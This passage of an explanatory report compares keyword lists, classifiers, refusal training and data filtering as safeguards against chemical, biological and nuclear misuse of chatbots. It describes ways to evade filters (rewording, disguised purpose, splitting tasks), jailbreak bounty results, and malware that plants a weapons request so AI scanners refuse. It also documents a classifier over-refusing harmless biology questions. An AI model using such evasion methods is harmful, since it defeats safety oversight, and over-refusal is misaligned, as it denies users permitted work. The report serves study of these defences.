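With both probes set to flag 1% of harmless exchanges, the new one caught 35.55% more of the harmful biology exchanges than the old one. This is a relative gain, so if the old probe caught 50%, the new one would catch about 68%. The old probe already had an AUROC of 97.4%, meaning a random harmful exchange had a 97.4% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one. A filter can do very well by that measure and still miss many harmful exchanges at the low false-positive rates developers need.

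He and colleagues therefore also used a stricter score, which considers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The results for chemistry are the most useful ones here, because the harmful exchanges stayed the same while the harmless ones changed. These are for the new probe on Llama 3.1, an open model, with 100 as a perfect score:

| Source of the harmless text | Strict score |
|---|---|
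| High-school and college science exams | 99.9 |
| Random everyday chats | 87.6 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 81.2 |
| Chatbot users' ordinary chemistry questions | 68.0 |

The probe performs very well on exam questions but much worse on real users' questions about chemistry. A developer that tests its filter on exam papers could easily conclude that it is safe for schools, though students presumably write more like the users in the last row. Biology showed a similar pattern. The probe scored 96.0 when the harmless text was everyday chat and 68.3 when it was also about biology, although the harmful exchanges differed there too.

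Another test set was closer to a pure test of keywords. He and colleagues took about 64 terms associated with biological weapons and had a language model put each into 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues, translations and typo corrections. They kept only the 448 prompts that a second model rated clearly innocent. Every probe, including the new one, did worse on these than on the main biology tests, as did a language model trained as a full classifier with hundreds of times as many trainable parameters. Dropping the more suspicious-looking prompts made the test easier than it could have been.

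The new probe correctly classified a novelist inventing a disease name as harmless, but it misclassified players asking for advice about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease. He and colleagues say that it still makes mistakes on long professional conversations full of technical terms. A lecturer working through a problem set on neutron transport would have that kind of conversation.

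### A word list used for measurement

A word list causes fewer problems when nobody depends on its decision or tries to get around it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) used two word lists to measure what a model had done. In the study, mostly by researchers at Amazon, 527 people without specialist expertise planned imaginary attacks, some with only a search engine and some with a model Amazon had not yet released. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

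One of several criteria was whether the model had given practical technical instructions. Gupta and colleagues labeled the conversations like this:

1. They collected 50 instructional exchanges and 25 non-instructional ones, and listed the words typical of instructions, such as "procedure" and "steps". They dropped any word that appeared in both groups.
2. They made a second list of scientific and technical words, such as "gram" and "kelvin", in a similar way.
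3. They labeled a conversation as instructional if at least one of the model's answers contained a word from each list.

The criterion was met if more than 70% of the plans made with the model involved at least one such conversation. The share was between 96% and 97.8% in all four weapon areas.

A list has advantages for this purpose because the participants had no reason to avoid the words, the rule treats every conversation alike, and another researcher can repeat the count. But the result doesn't show much, since even a cake recipe has steps and grams. Gupta and colleagues argue that the method will rarely miss an instructional conversation, because one matching answer is enough. For the same reason, it will easily label other conversations by accident, and the paper gives no measured error rate. The study produced 6,829 conversations for 353 plans, or about 19 per plan. If each conversation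 had a 10% chance of matching by accident, independently of the others, about 86% of plans would still pass by having at least one match.

The experts' judgments varied far more than the word lists' results. The experts rated the instruction as expert-level in 69% of the plans for chemical weapons and 19% of those for biological weapons, while the word lists gave 97.8% and 96%. Only radiological weapons (which spread radiation without a nuclear explosion) met the study's standard for material uplift. A measure that gives nearly the same result in every area can't show where the danger is. A count like this may help find conversations that experts should read, but it shouldn't replace expert review.

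### Refusal training and harmless look-alikes

A model that refuses everything would pass any test made up only of dangerous requests, so researchers add harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, an early set from 2023, includes questions about "killing" a computer process. OR-Bench is a later and much larger set, written with help from language models. FORTRESS, from 2025, pairs dangerous requests written by experts with harmless versions.

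In SecureBio's recent test of GPT-6 Astra, the model's refusals and monitor together blocked about 17 percentage points more of the harmful biology requests than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, and about 4 points more of the harmless ones. If 1 in 1,000 such requests were harmful, Sol's safeguards would block about 15 harmless requests for each harmful one, and Astra's about 57. For each additional harmful request blocked, Astra's safeguards would block around 220 additional harmless ones. A developer can get the same kind of trade by lowering the threshold of an unchanged filter, so these figures don't mean that Astra's safeguards are worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how much harm the additional harmful requests could do.

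OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-Rosalind-6 isolates the effect of refusals, because the two models have the same weights. Astra refused 19.8 percentage points more of the questions and scored 15 points lower. If the two models otherwise answered alike, Astra would have answered about three in four of the extra refused questions correctly. All the questions concerned biological risk, so the result provides little evidence about how refusals affect a student's ordinary homework.

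Amazon's study included a before-and-after test. After finding uplift for radiological weapons, the company added examples of the problem to the model's training and updated its content-moderation system. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when Amazon repeated the test. The test measured the quality of people's plans, which is more relevant than a count of refusals. But Amazon changed the training and the filter together, so nobody can tell which one worked, and the published account gives no figures for harmless requests blocked.

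The biology experiment also compared data filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of later training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Like refusal training, circuit breaking changes a model that has already learned the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that the two methods did about equally well on direct questions. They then trained the models a little further on text from Wikipedia, as a company might when adapting a model to its own business. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge. The filtered models also held up through 10,000 steps of training on the unwanted biology itself, although O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a very large amount.

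The result reversed when the researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer. The filtered models used it to answer correctly, while circuit breaking impaired models' ability to do this. So removing documents from training does little to stop a model that can find the same information on the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer could give trusted users' models access to a database of dual-use material and withhold it from everyone else. A university reactor course might get its advanced material that way.

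### Tests with nuclear items

Much of this research is labelled CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) but has little or no nuclear content. The harmful examples used by He and colleagues came from biology and chemistry. Chen and colleagues tried to remove information about all four kinds of weapon, but they measured the effect with questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge that covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Their closest check for damage to harmless knowledge also used chemistry and biology questions. These results would look much the same whether the filter removed exactly the nuclear weapons information or also removed half of reactor physics.

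The Amazon study included a nuclear part, with 135 participants and 91 plans made with the model's help. Gupta and colleagues asked these participants to plan how a smuggler would obtain material for a weapon and move it across a border, so the exercise did not test help with weapon design. Matching against the word lists found technical instructions for 97% of the plans. Experts rated the instruction as expert-level in 26%, and the study found no substantial uplift.

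The experts also estimated how likely the plans were to succeed in delivering the material. The technical experts' estimates averaged 8%, and those of the specialists in terrorism and security averaged 14%. Both are below the study's threshold of 17%, which is the share of 23 known thefts or transfers of high-threat nuclear material in which the authorities did not recover the material. The threshold is rough because there were only four such cases, and one fewer would have lowered it to 13%.

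This leaves the test by Anthropic and NNSA as the main published measurement of a filter on nuclear prompts, and it did not include a keyword list for comparison. The developer could easily run a list of textbook terms over the same 300 or so prompts and publish both sets of errors. The list might well also catch about 95% of the concerning prompts, so the more interesting figure would be how many of the harmless ones it flagged.

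### Misses, false alarms and cost

None of these experiments compares a keyword list, a classifier and a refusal-trained model on the same conversations, so the table draws on separate tests and on how each mechanism works.

| Mechanism | Typical miss | Typical false alarm | Cost | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | A description that avoids the listed words | Ordinary writing in the same field, and other uses of the words | Almost nothing | Anyone who has the list |
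| Topic classifier | A request that seems to be about another subject | Nearly every student and specialist in the subject | Low, since a small model is enough | The developer; others can only send messages and watch what happens |
| Harm classifier | Harmful requests unlike its training examples | Specialist talk full of sensitive terms, and games | From about 1% to 24% extra computing in Anthropic's systems | The developer and testers it invites |
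| Refusal training | A request with a cover story that deceives the model | Harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones | Paid during training, with no second model to run | Anyone can see the refusals, but only the developer sees the training examples |
| Filtering of training data | Information that the user supplies or the model looks up | Harmless documents, which leave gaps in what the model knows | Under 1% of training computing in the biology experiment | Anyone, if the developer publishes the filter |

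## Adversarial tests of how hard the filters are to evade

Most comparisons of keyword lists and classifiers use text whose writers weren't trying to get past a filter. A weapon maker would try, and would probably keep trying after the first refusal. Developers therefore pay people to attack their filters, and measure how long the attackers take to succeed.

### Four kinds of evasion

An attacker can change the wording, disguise the purpose, spread the task over many requests, or move to a model that nobody monitors.

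A keyword list fails completely when a user replaces the listed words. A topic classifier still works after ordinary rewording but fails once the text no longer seems to be about the subject. Harm classifiers and refusal training can both fail on wording unlike their training examples. A classifier that processes the question and answer together still has a good chance of detecting a disguised request, because the two must make sense together for the user to learn anything.

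Heavy disguise also makes the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science under two attacks of this kind. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack removed half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about 85%. This gap is a bad sign, because attackers can presumably look for disguises that lower accuracy even less.

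Disguising the purpose of a request makes no difference to a keyword list or a topic classifier unless it also hides the subject, since neither filters by purpose. It works better against refusal training, because the user's stated reason affects whether the model refuses, and against a harm classifier that also uses that reason. Checks on the answer still apply, as does vetting of users who want wider access.

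If an attacker spreads a task over many requests, a harm classifier and a refusal-trained model may let every request through. A keyword list or topic classifier may flag some of them, but it also flags students who ask the same questions. The remaining layer is account monitoring, which fails if the attacker uses several accounts or companies. The attacker still has to know how the parts of the task fit together.

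A model that nobody monitors has no classifier or keyword list to defeat, and the user may be able to remove its refusal training. Limits on what the model learned still apply, as do controls on nuclear material.

### Anthropic's 2025 trials

The first large trial tested a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, with rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues recruited participants through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for reporting security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Participants were offered up to $15,000 to find one method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. The commonly cited figure of "over 3,000 hours" of testing is the low end of an estimate from usage logs, and the central estimate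 is 4,720 hours.

A language model graded the answers against those of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. None of the 113 reports had successful answers to all ten questions, though nine had them for more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's full level of detail, no report had more than five successes. Only four reports had a successful answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 had one to the easiest.

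Many of the best scores probably overstate the help given, because participants found ways to earn points from the grader with long answers or innocuous versions of the questions.

Sharma and colleagues also tried a random sample of the participants' queries on four versions of the system:

| Version | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Refusal training only | about 14% |
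| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model usually gave nothing useful, apparently because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the safeguards. Refusal training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the classifiers stopped nearly all the rest.

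However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, and almost any filter is hard to evade if it blocks nearly half of everything. Later improvements cut the refusal rate for the same weapon areas to about 1.74%. A version with rules only for chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic says wasn't statistically significant. In an automated test, this version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

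In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that guarded against chemical weapons questions. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did so on the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be on the border, and paid the four $55,000 in total. (Claude graded this contest, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions, so the contest had false positives of its own.)

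The contest was easier than real misuse in two ways. Participants learned from the grader at once whether an answer was good enough, while somebody with a real recipe could find out only by trying it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses. However, participants had only a week, and a determined group could keep trying for longer.

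### The 2026 system and its refusal rate

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar trials on four designs, but with eight questions. They counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
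| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 flaws in the oldest design could be exploited on all eight questions. The last row shows the finished system, which people attacked for an estimated 1,736 hours. No attack got it to answer all eight questions in even half as much detail as the unguarded model.

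The finished system has the lowest rate of flaws, but that rate is based on a single flaw. If the system were no better than the oldest design, testers would find 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result doesn't distinguish it from the two intermediate designs at all. This calculation is rough because attempts by the same person aren't independent and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between trials.

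During its month in the background, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% rate from 2025. The drop is only about a third compared with the older design in the table, which refused 0.073%. Both intermediate designs refused less than the finished one. None of these rates measures how often the system refuses questions about nuclear physics, which are a tiny part of the traffic.

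### What "no universal jailbreak found" establishes

The phrase means that particular people, with a certain amount of time and money, didn't find a single method that worked across a particular list of questions. This is useful evidence because a novice who needs help with many steps and can't check the answers needs a method that works reliably.

But 1,736 hours isn't long enough to show that such methods are very rare. If testers find them at a steady average rate, finding none in that time is consistent, by the usual statistical convention, with one in every 580 hours or so. That's about fifteen weeks of work for one person. The 2025 public contest produced one in about 3,700 hours, and a system no stronger than that one would have had a 63% chance of surviving 1,736 hours. (The two groups of testers may have differed in skill, so these figures are only a guide.)

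Nobody in the reward programme got the cascade to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

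These tests also provide little evidence about somebody who needs only one answer. Using a simple model that treats a weapon project as a series of equally hard, independent steps, Sharma and colleagues estimated that their safeguards could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude if there are many steps. A trained physicist who is stuck on one calculation doesn't need help with the other steps, and that question may be one of the easier ones to get past the filter. According to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), researchers at Cisco obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in a test reported in July 2026.

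### Measurements by outsiders

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer, but it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

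The 40-fold increase compares two systems on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, so it doesn't show a general trend. AISI found much less progress elsewhere. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) put the time needed to break the safeguards at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI found hardly any link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences. A developer that has concentrated on biology may therefore have a much weaker nuclear filter, though AISI published no separate figure for nuclear requests.

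FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, included nuclear requests in a July 2026 comparison of four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every area tested, and finding such a method for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. It warns that this "is not a certificate of safety", because it tried only some known kinds of attack and assumed an attacker with little skill.

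An attacker can choose among these models. If all four could give the same nuclear help, the two strong filters would mostly divert a determined attacker to the models with weaker filters. The strong filters might still stop someone who gives up after the first refusal.

### Setting off a filter on purpose

Some attackers want to trigger the filter. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, June 2026) described spyware that contained text about nuclear and biological weapons in a comment, a part of a program that the computer ignores when it runs the code. The text was apparently meant to disrupt security tools that use a language model to inspect suspicious files.

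A second case came to light in August. ESET, a security company, found a malicious script with a comment requesting help to build a nuclear weapon. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used the script against a target in Ukraine. The group apparently hoped that the model inspecting the file would refuse to continue before it reached the harmful code. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reports this aim but names no scanner that the attackers stopped, so it is unproven that the tactic worked.

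Even so, the method exploits a weakness of subject filters. A keyword list or topic classifier will flag the comment because it mentions nuclear weapons. A harm classifier may flag it too, because the comment asks for help with one, even though nobody wants the answer. The attackers only have to cause a false positive, which requires no evasion or knowledge of nuclear physics. A developer who lowers the threshold to catch more weapon makers makes false positives easier to cause.

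The remedy is mostly to change the software around the filter. According to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」*, ESET advises companies never to let a single language model decide whether code is safe, and to treat a missing answer as a reason for further checks. If the model refused to analyze a file, a scanner that followed this advice would send the file to another tool or a person. The planted request would then draw attention to the file, since ordinary scripts rarely contain questions about how to make nuclear weapons.

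### Models that anyone can download

A provider's filter runs on the provider's computers, between the user and the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without that filter. The developer can't see the conversations, ban an account or fix a weakness in copies that people already have. The published model keeps its refusal training, but AISI says that users can remove it cheaply with basic techniques. Davies said the open models AISI tested were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

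Filtering the training data is more promising, as the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggested. AISI was more cautious in October 2026, when it found that such filtering was effective and selective in protein models, but that its effects might not last if someone trained the model further.

The value of a provider's filter therefore depends partly on how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If nuclear knowledge follows a similar pattern, which nobody has shown publicly, a filter on the best closed model would keep a new capability out of unfiltered use for less than a year. AISI argues that such a delay gives governments time to prepare. The delay would do less to hold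 back a state weapons programme, which can take years and can wait for the next open model.

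## What a broad topic classifier blocked in public use

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the public, with a filter that sent most questions about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. This is the best-documented case of a topic classifier in public use. The filter didn't cover nuclear physics, so the case is useful here mainly for showing how such a classifier treats ordinary teaching and research in a science.

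### Blocking a whole subject on purpose

Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. At the launch, Anthropic said it no longer relied on them because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become much better at real scientific work. Its example was a virus that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. Without special training, the new models were better than software built for work on proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

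Anthropic didn't have a filter ready that could distinguish gene therapy from weapons work. Waiting for one would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months, so the company launched Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries blocked", according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When the classifier flagged a query in one of Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Companies whose software used the model through the API got a refusal unless they had set up the fallback themselves.

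Anthropic has a reasonable defence of the first few weeks. If it had held Fable back, biologists would have gone on using Opus 4.8, which is what they got anyway. The defence weakens with time, since the alternative to a crude filter is then a better filter and no longer a delayed model. (Fable was also unavailable for nearly three weeks after a US export-control order of 12 June, so the public used the launch filter for only about forty days before Anthropic revised it.)

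### What the average hides

Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That rate includes sessions from programmers and novelists who never asked about biology. If 3% of sessions involved biology and the classifier fired in every one of them, biology would add only three percentage points to the rate. Since Anthropic meant to block nearly the whole subject, the rate mostly reflects how few users ask about the blocked subjects. The rate is still far above the 0.05% of queries that the company's narrower weapons classifier would have blocked, though a session can contain many queries.

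Organisations that evaluate new models ask more science questions than the average user, and most of them met the filter more often. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives these rates:

| Requests | Share refused or handed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| All users' sessions (Anthropic's figure) | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis' index of ten tests | about 8% |
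| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

Vals AI scored the model twice, first accepting the replacement answers from Opus and then counting every refusal as a failure. The overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. So Opus must have correctly answered nearly 38% of the GPQA Diamond questions after the classifier blocked them.

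A block does less harm when a fallback model answers the question than when the user gets a refusal. With Opus answering the blocked questions, Fable ranked second among all the models on GPQA Diamond, so a student whose exam question goes to Opus loses almost nothing. Switching models partway through a longer task may do more harm. On Agents' Last Exam, the system completed 17.6% of the tasks that involved a switch and 22.8% of those that Fable did alone, although the two groups of tasks may not have been equally hard.

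### 120 exam questions

An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives the clearest picture of what the classifier blocked. Its author took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and sent each one to Fable in a separate session with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. The author then sent the same questions to Opus 4.8, which answered all 120. Fable's results were as follows:

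| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

The classifier blocked 43 questions, or 36%. That total depends on the choice of subjects, because the classifier blocked 72% of questions in the four subjects related to biology or chemistry and none in the other four. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes, one about muscle recovery after hard exercise, and one about how many phases (such as liquid and vapour) can coexist in a mixture, a topic that physics and engineering students also learn.

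Anthropic wanted to block almost all of biology, so by that standard the classifier handled high-school biology correctly and erred only in letting through four virology questions. If the goal is to stop weapon makers, all 43 blocks were false positives, because anybody can download these questions and their answers.

The classifier blocked high-school biology questions more often than virology questions, a result the test's author emphasizes. With only 15 questions in each subject, this is weak evidence that the true rates differ. If they were equal, a difference this large in either direction would still occur about one time in ten. It is safer to conclude that the classifier also blocked elementary material.

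Fable also had a classifier for computer security. Anthropic had aimed it at hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program, and it let all 15 exam questions through. Fable nearly always refused Vals AI's cybersecurity questions, which were presumably closer to such tasks. A filter aimed at what people are trying to do can evidently allow textbook questions, even if it is strict about everything else.

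The test has several other weaknesses. Its author is unknown, though the write-up lists the data files and scripts needed to repeat it. The first 15 questions in a subject aren't a random sample. Even if they were, 15 blocks out of 15 would be consistent with a true rate as low as 82%, and no blocks in 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics would be consistent with a rate of up to about 6%. The author used only Claude Code, in a mode where blocks appeared as errors instead of fallbacks. The write-up has no date and warns that Anthropic can change the classifier at any time without changing the model. The results fit the launch version and probably don't describe later ones.

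The test also included no physics questions. MMLU has them at high-school and college level, so repeating the test with those questions could have shown, with little extra work, whether the filter also blocked questions in a neighbouring science.

### Complaints from users

Users' complaints suggest that the problem went well beyond exam questions. When Fable returned at the start of July, the physician Derya Unutmaz posted a screenshot in which it appeared to refuse a request for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. NDTV Profit also reported complaints about questions on mitochondria and on how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. The notice shown to users said that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work.

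People post the silliest blocks they can find, so screenshots can't establish how often harmless requests are blocked. But they show the same kind of question being blocked as in the exam test, and Anthropic didn't dispute them. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, had acknowledged at the launch that some harmless requests would be blocked, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that Fable wouldn't help people who were using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease. His complaint was at least partly about a separate restriction on AI research, so it is weaker evidence about the biology filter.

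Some of the damage was commercial. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). An interruption can also disrupt more than one answer. Users reported that some sessions stopped mid-task (Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026)), and where several AI agents work together, an error in one can halt the rest.

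### The August revision

Anthropic replaced the classifier in early August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. It used the new constitution to prepare training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now usually help with symptoms, lab results and school biology.

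Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic argues that harmless and harmful research in these fields can look the same. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on the toxic parts of snake venom.

Anthropic explains the remaining false positives with a diagram that arranges requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use research in between. The classifier blocks everything past a boundary that Anthropic deliberately sets slightly inside the harmless side, so it also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this strip a safety margin. A margin makes sense if attackers disguise their requests as harmless ones, because a slight disguise won't get them past the boundary. At launch the margin included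 requests about giraffes and caterpillars, and the revision made it much narrower.

Under this scheme, a vaccine researcher whose question about a virus goes to Opus is not a false positive at all, because Anthropic has decided to block dual-use work. This affects how to read the company's claim, in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, that biology was among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. The claim may be true by the company's definition while most professional virologists still can't use the model for their work. (Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before any answer appears, to discourage people from probing the filter. And since the classifier checks files, search results and saved memory too, it can block a conversation over text that the user never typed.)

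The 85% figure alone can't show whether the classifier improved, since a higher threshold on the old one would also have reduced fallbacks. Suppose users send 10,000 biology requests, of which 1,000 are harmful or dual-use, and the launch classifier blocks 9,500. Two very different revisions would both cut the number of blocks by 85%:

| Classifier | Harmful or dual-use requests blocked (of 1,000) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,000) | Total blocked |
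|---|---|---|---|
| Launch version | 1,000 | 8,500 | 9,500 |
| Revision that separates them well | 980 | 445 | 1,425 |
| Revision that is merely looser | 700 | 725 | 1,425 |

The August announcement doesn't include a detection rate, which would show which of the two Anthropic built. Anthropic says only that the classifier still generally fires when it should. Publishing a rate seems feasible, since Anthropic gave 94.8% for its nuclear classifier a year earlier. If the new classifier does miss very little, the 85% reflects badly on the old one, because at least that share of its blocks were on requests that Anthropic's rules now allow.

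Anthropic later described the 85% reduction more narrowly. In August the figure applied to all biology-related fallbacks, but *Made with Fable 5.1*, published by Anthropic in September, applies it to harmless requests about "elementary biology and medical questions". If the narrower description is right, total biology fallbacks fell by less than 85%. Anthropic was restating the August result, measured against the original launch, although press coverage of Fable 5.1 could give the impression of a second cut of the same size.

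Biology blocks fell further in November with Fable 5.2. Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer of them than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across three of its products, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the two percentages measured the same thing, which isn't certain, blocks would now be at about 9% of the launch level. The classifier still blocks most biology research tasks. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the reported figures again cover only the blocks.

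### Checking the person instead of the text

Better rules can stop the classifier from blocking the giraffe question, but they can't help a virologist whose legitimate request reads exactly like a weapon maker's. For these users, Anthropic set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, which vets people and then gives them models with looser biology safeguards. The safeguards in other areas stay on. Members can use Claude Mythos, which has the same underlying model as Fable.

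Vetting helps only to the extent that it excludes weapon makers more often than it excludes scientists. Suppose 1 in 100,000 applicants is a weapon maker, and the programme admits 10% of the weapon makers and half of the genuine scientists. About 1 in 500,000 members will then be a weapon maker. That is only a fifth of the share among applicants, and the programme turns away half of the scientists to achieve it. The weapon makers it admits will probably also be those with real qualifications, who could make the most of the help.

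Anthropic has said this risk is real. Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* says the company reported in September that it had caught and stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters story, more cautiously describes these as cases where the models *could* have been used toward such weapons, and notes that the claim had met some scepticism. Either way, a biology degree evidently doesn't show what someone intends, so the company has to keep monitoring the people it has vetted.

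Monitoring reduces users' privacy. From the launch in June, Anthropic kept all conversations with Fable and Mythos for 30 days so that it could look for misuse across many requests. It logs each time an employee reads them. After 30 days Anthropic deletes the conversations, unless an automated system has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. The exception for flagged conversations could matter a good deal to virologists, whose ordinary work is likely to be flagged. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable at launch because it would have had to leave its secret questions on Anthropic's servers. A laboratory might have the same objection to leaving data about an unpublished drug candidate there.

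Anthropic has since developed a system that monitors conversations in storage the customer controls, but in November it was still in private testing. Until the system is available, Anthropic is letting some cybersecurity customers avoid the 30-day rule, but its *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions no such exemption for life scientists.

Access has also been slow and unequal. In June Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers would get access within weeks. By the start of September it had enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to organisations in the United States. The company expanded the programme later in the autumn. Meanwhile it offered scientists around the world 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026). A subscription reduces the price of Claude but doesn't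 exempt a biologist from Fable's filter. Anthropic also does its own laboratory biology, so it is deciding how much to help people who may become its competitors.

OpenAI's equivalent has similar limits. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which admits that its standard safeguards create "high friction for some researchers". Under the terms of OpenAI's trusted access for biology, customers may do only the work described in their approved application. The permitted uses include "institutionally supervised scientific education", so a university could apply on behalf of a course, but someone learning alone has no institution to apply through.

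## Nuclear science teaching under content filters

A 120-question test showed how Fable's filter treated school biology, but no one seems to have published a similar test of a chatbot filter on a nuclear course. When Anthropic announced its nuclear classifier, it warned that an overcautious system "might refuse legitimate nuclear engineering coursework". How likely a refusal is depends on the part of the course and on whether the filter screens for nuclear topics or for requests for help with a weapon.

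### A syllabus, topic by topic

The table goes through an ordinary course and compares what would trigger a keyword list or topic classifier with what a harm classifier would have to detect.

| Part of the course | Words and subjects shared with weapons work | What a harm classifier would have to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fission and chain reactions | Critical mass, neutrons, plutonium | Whether the question is about principles and reactors or about making an explosive |
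| Fuel cycle | Enrichment, centrifuges, reprocessing | Whether it stays with general theory or asks for the working details of a plant |
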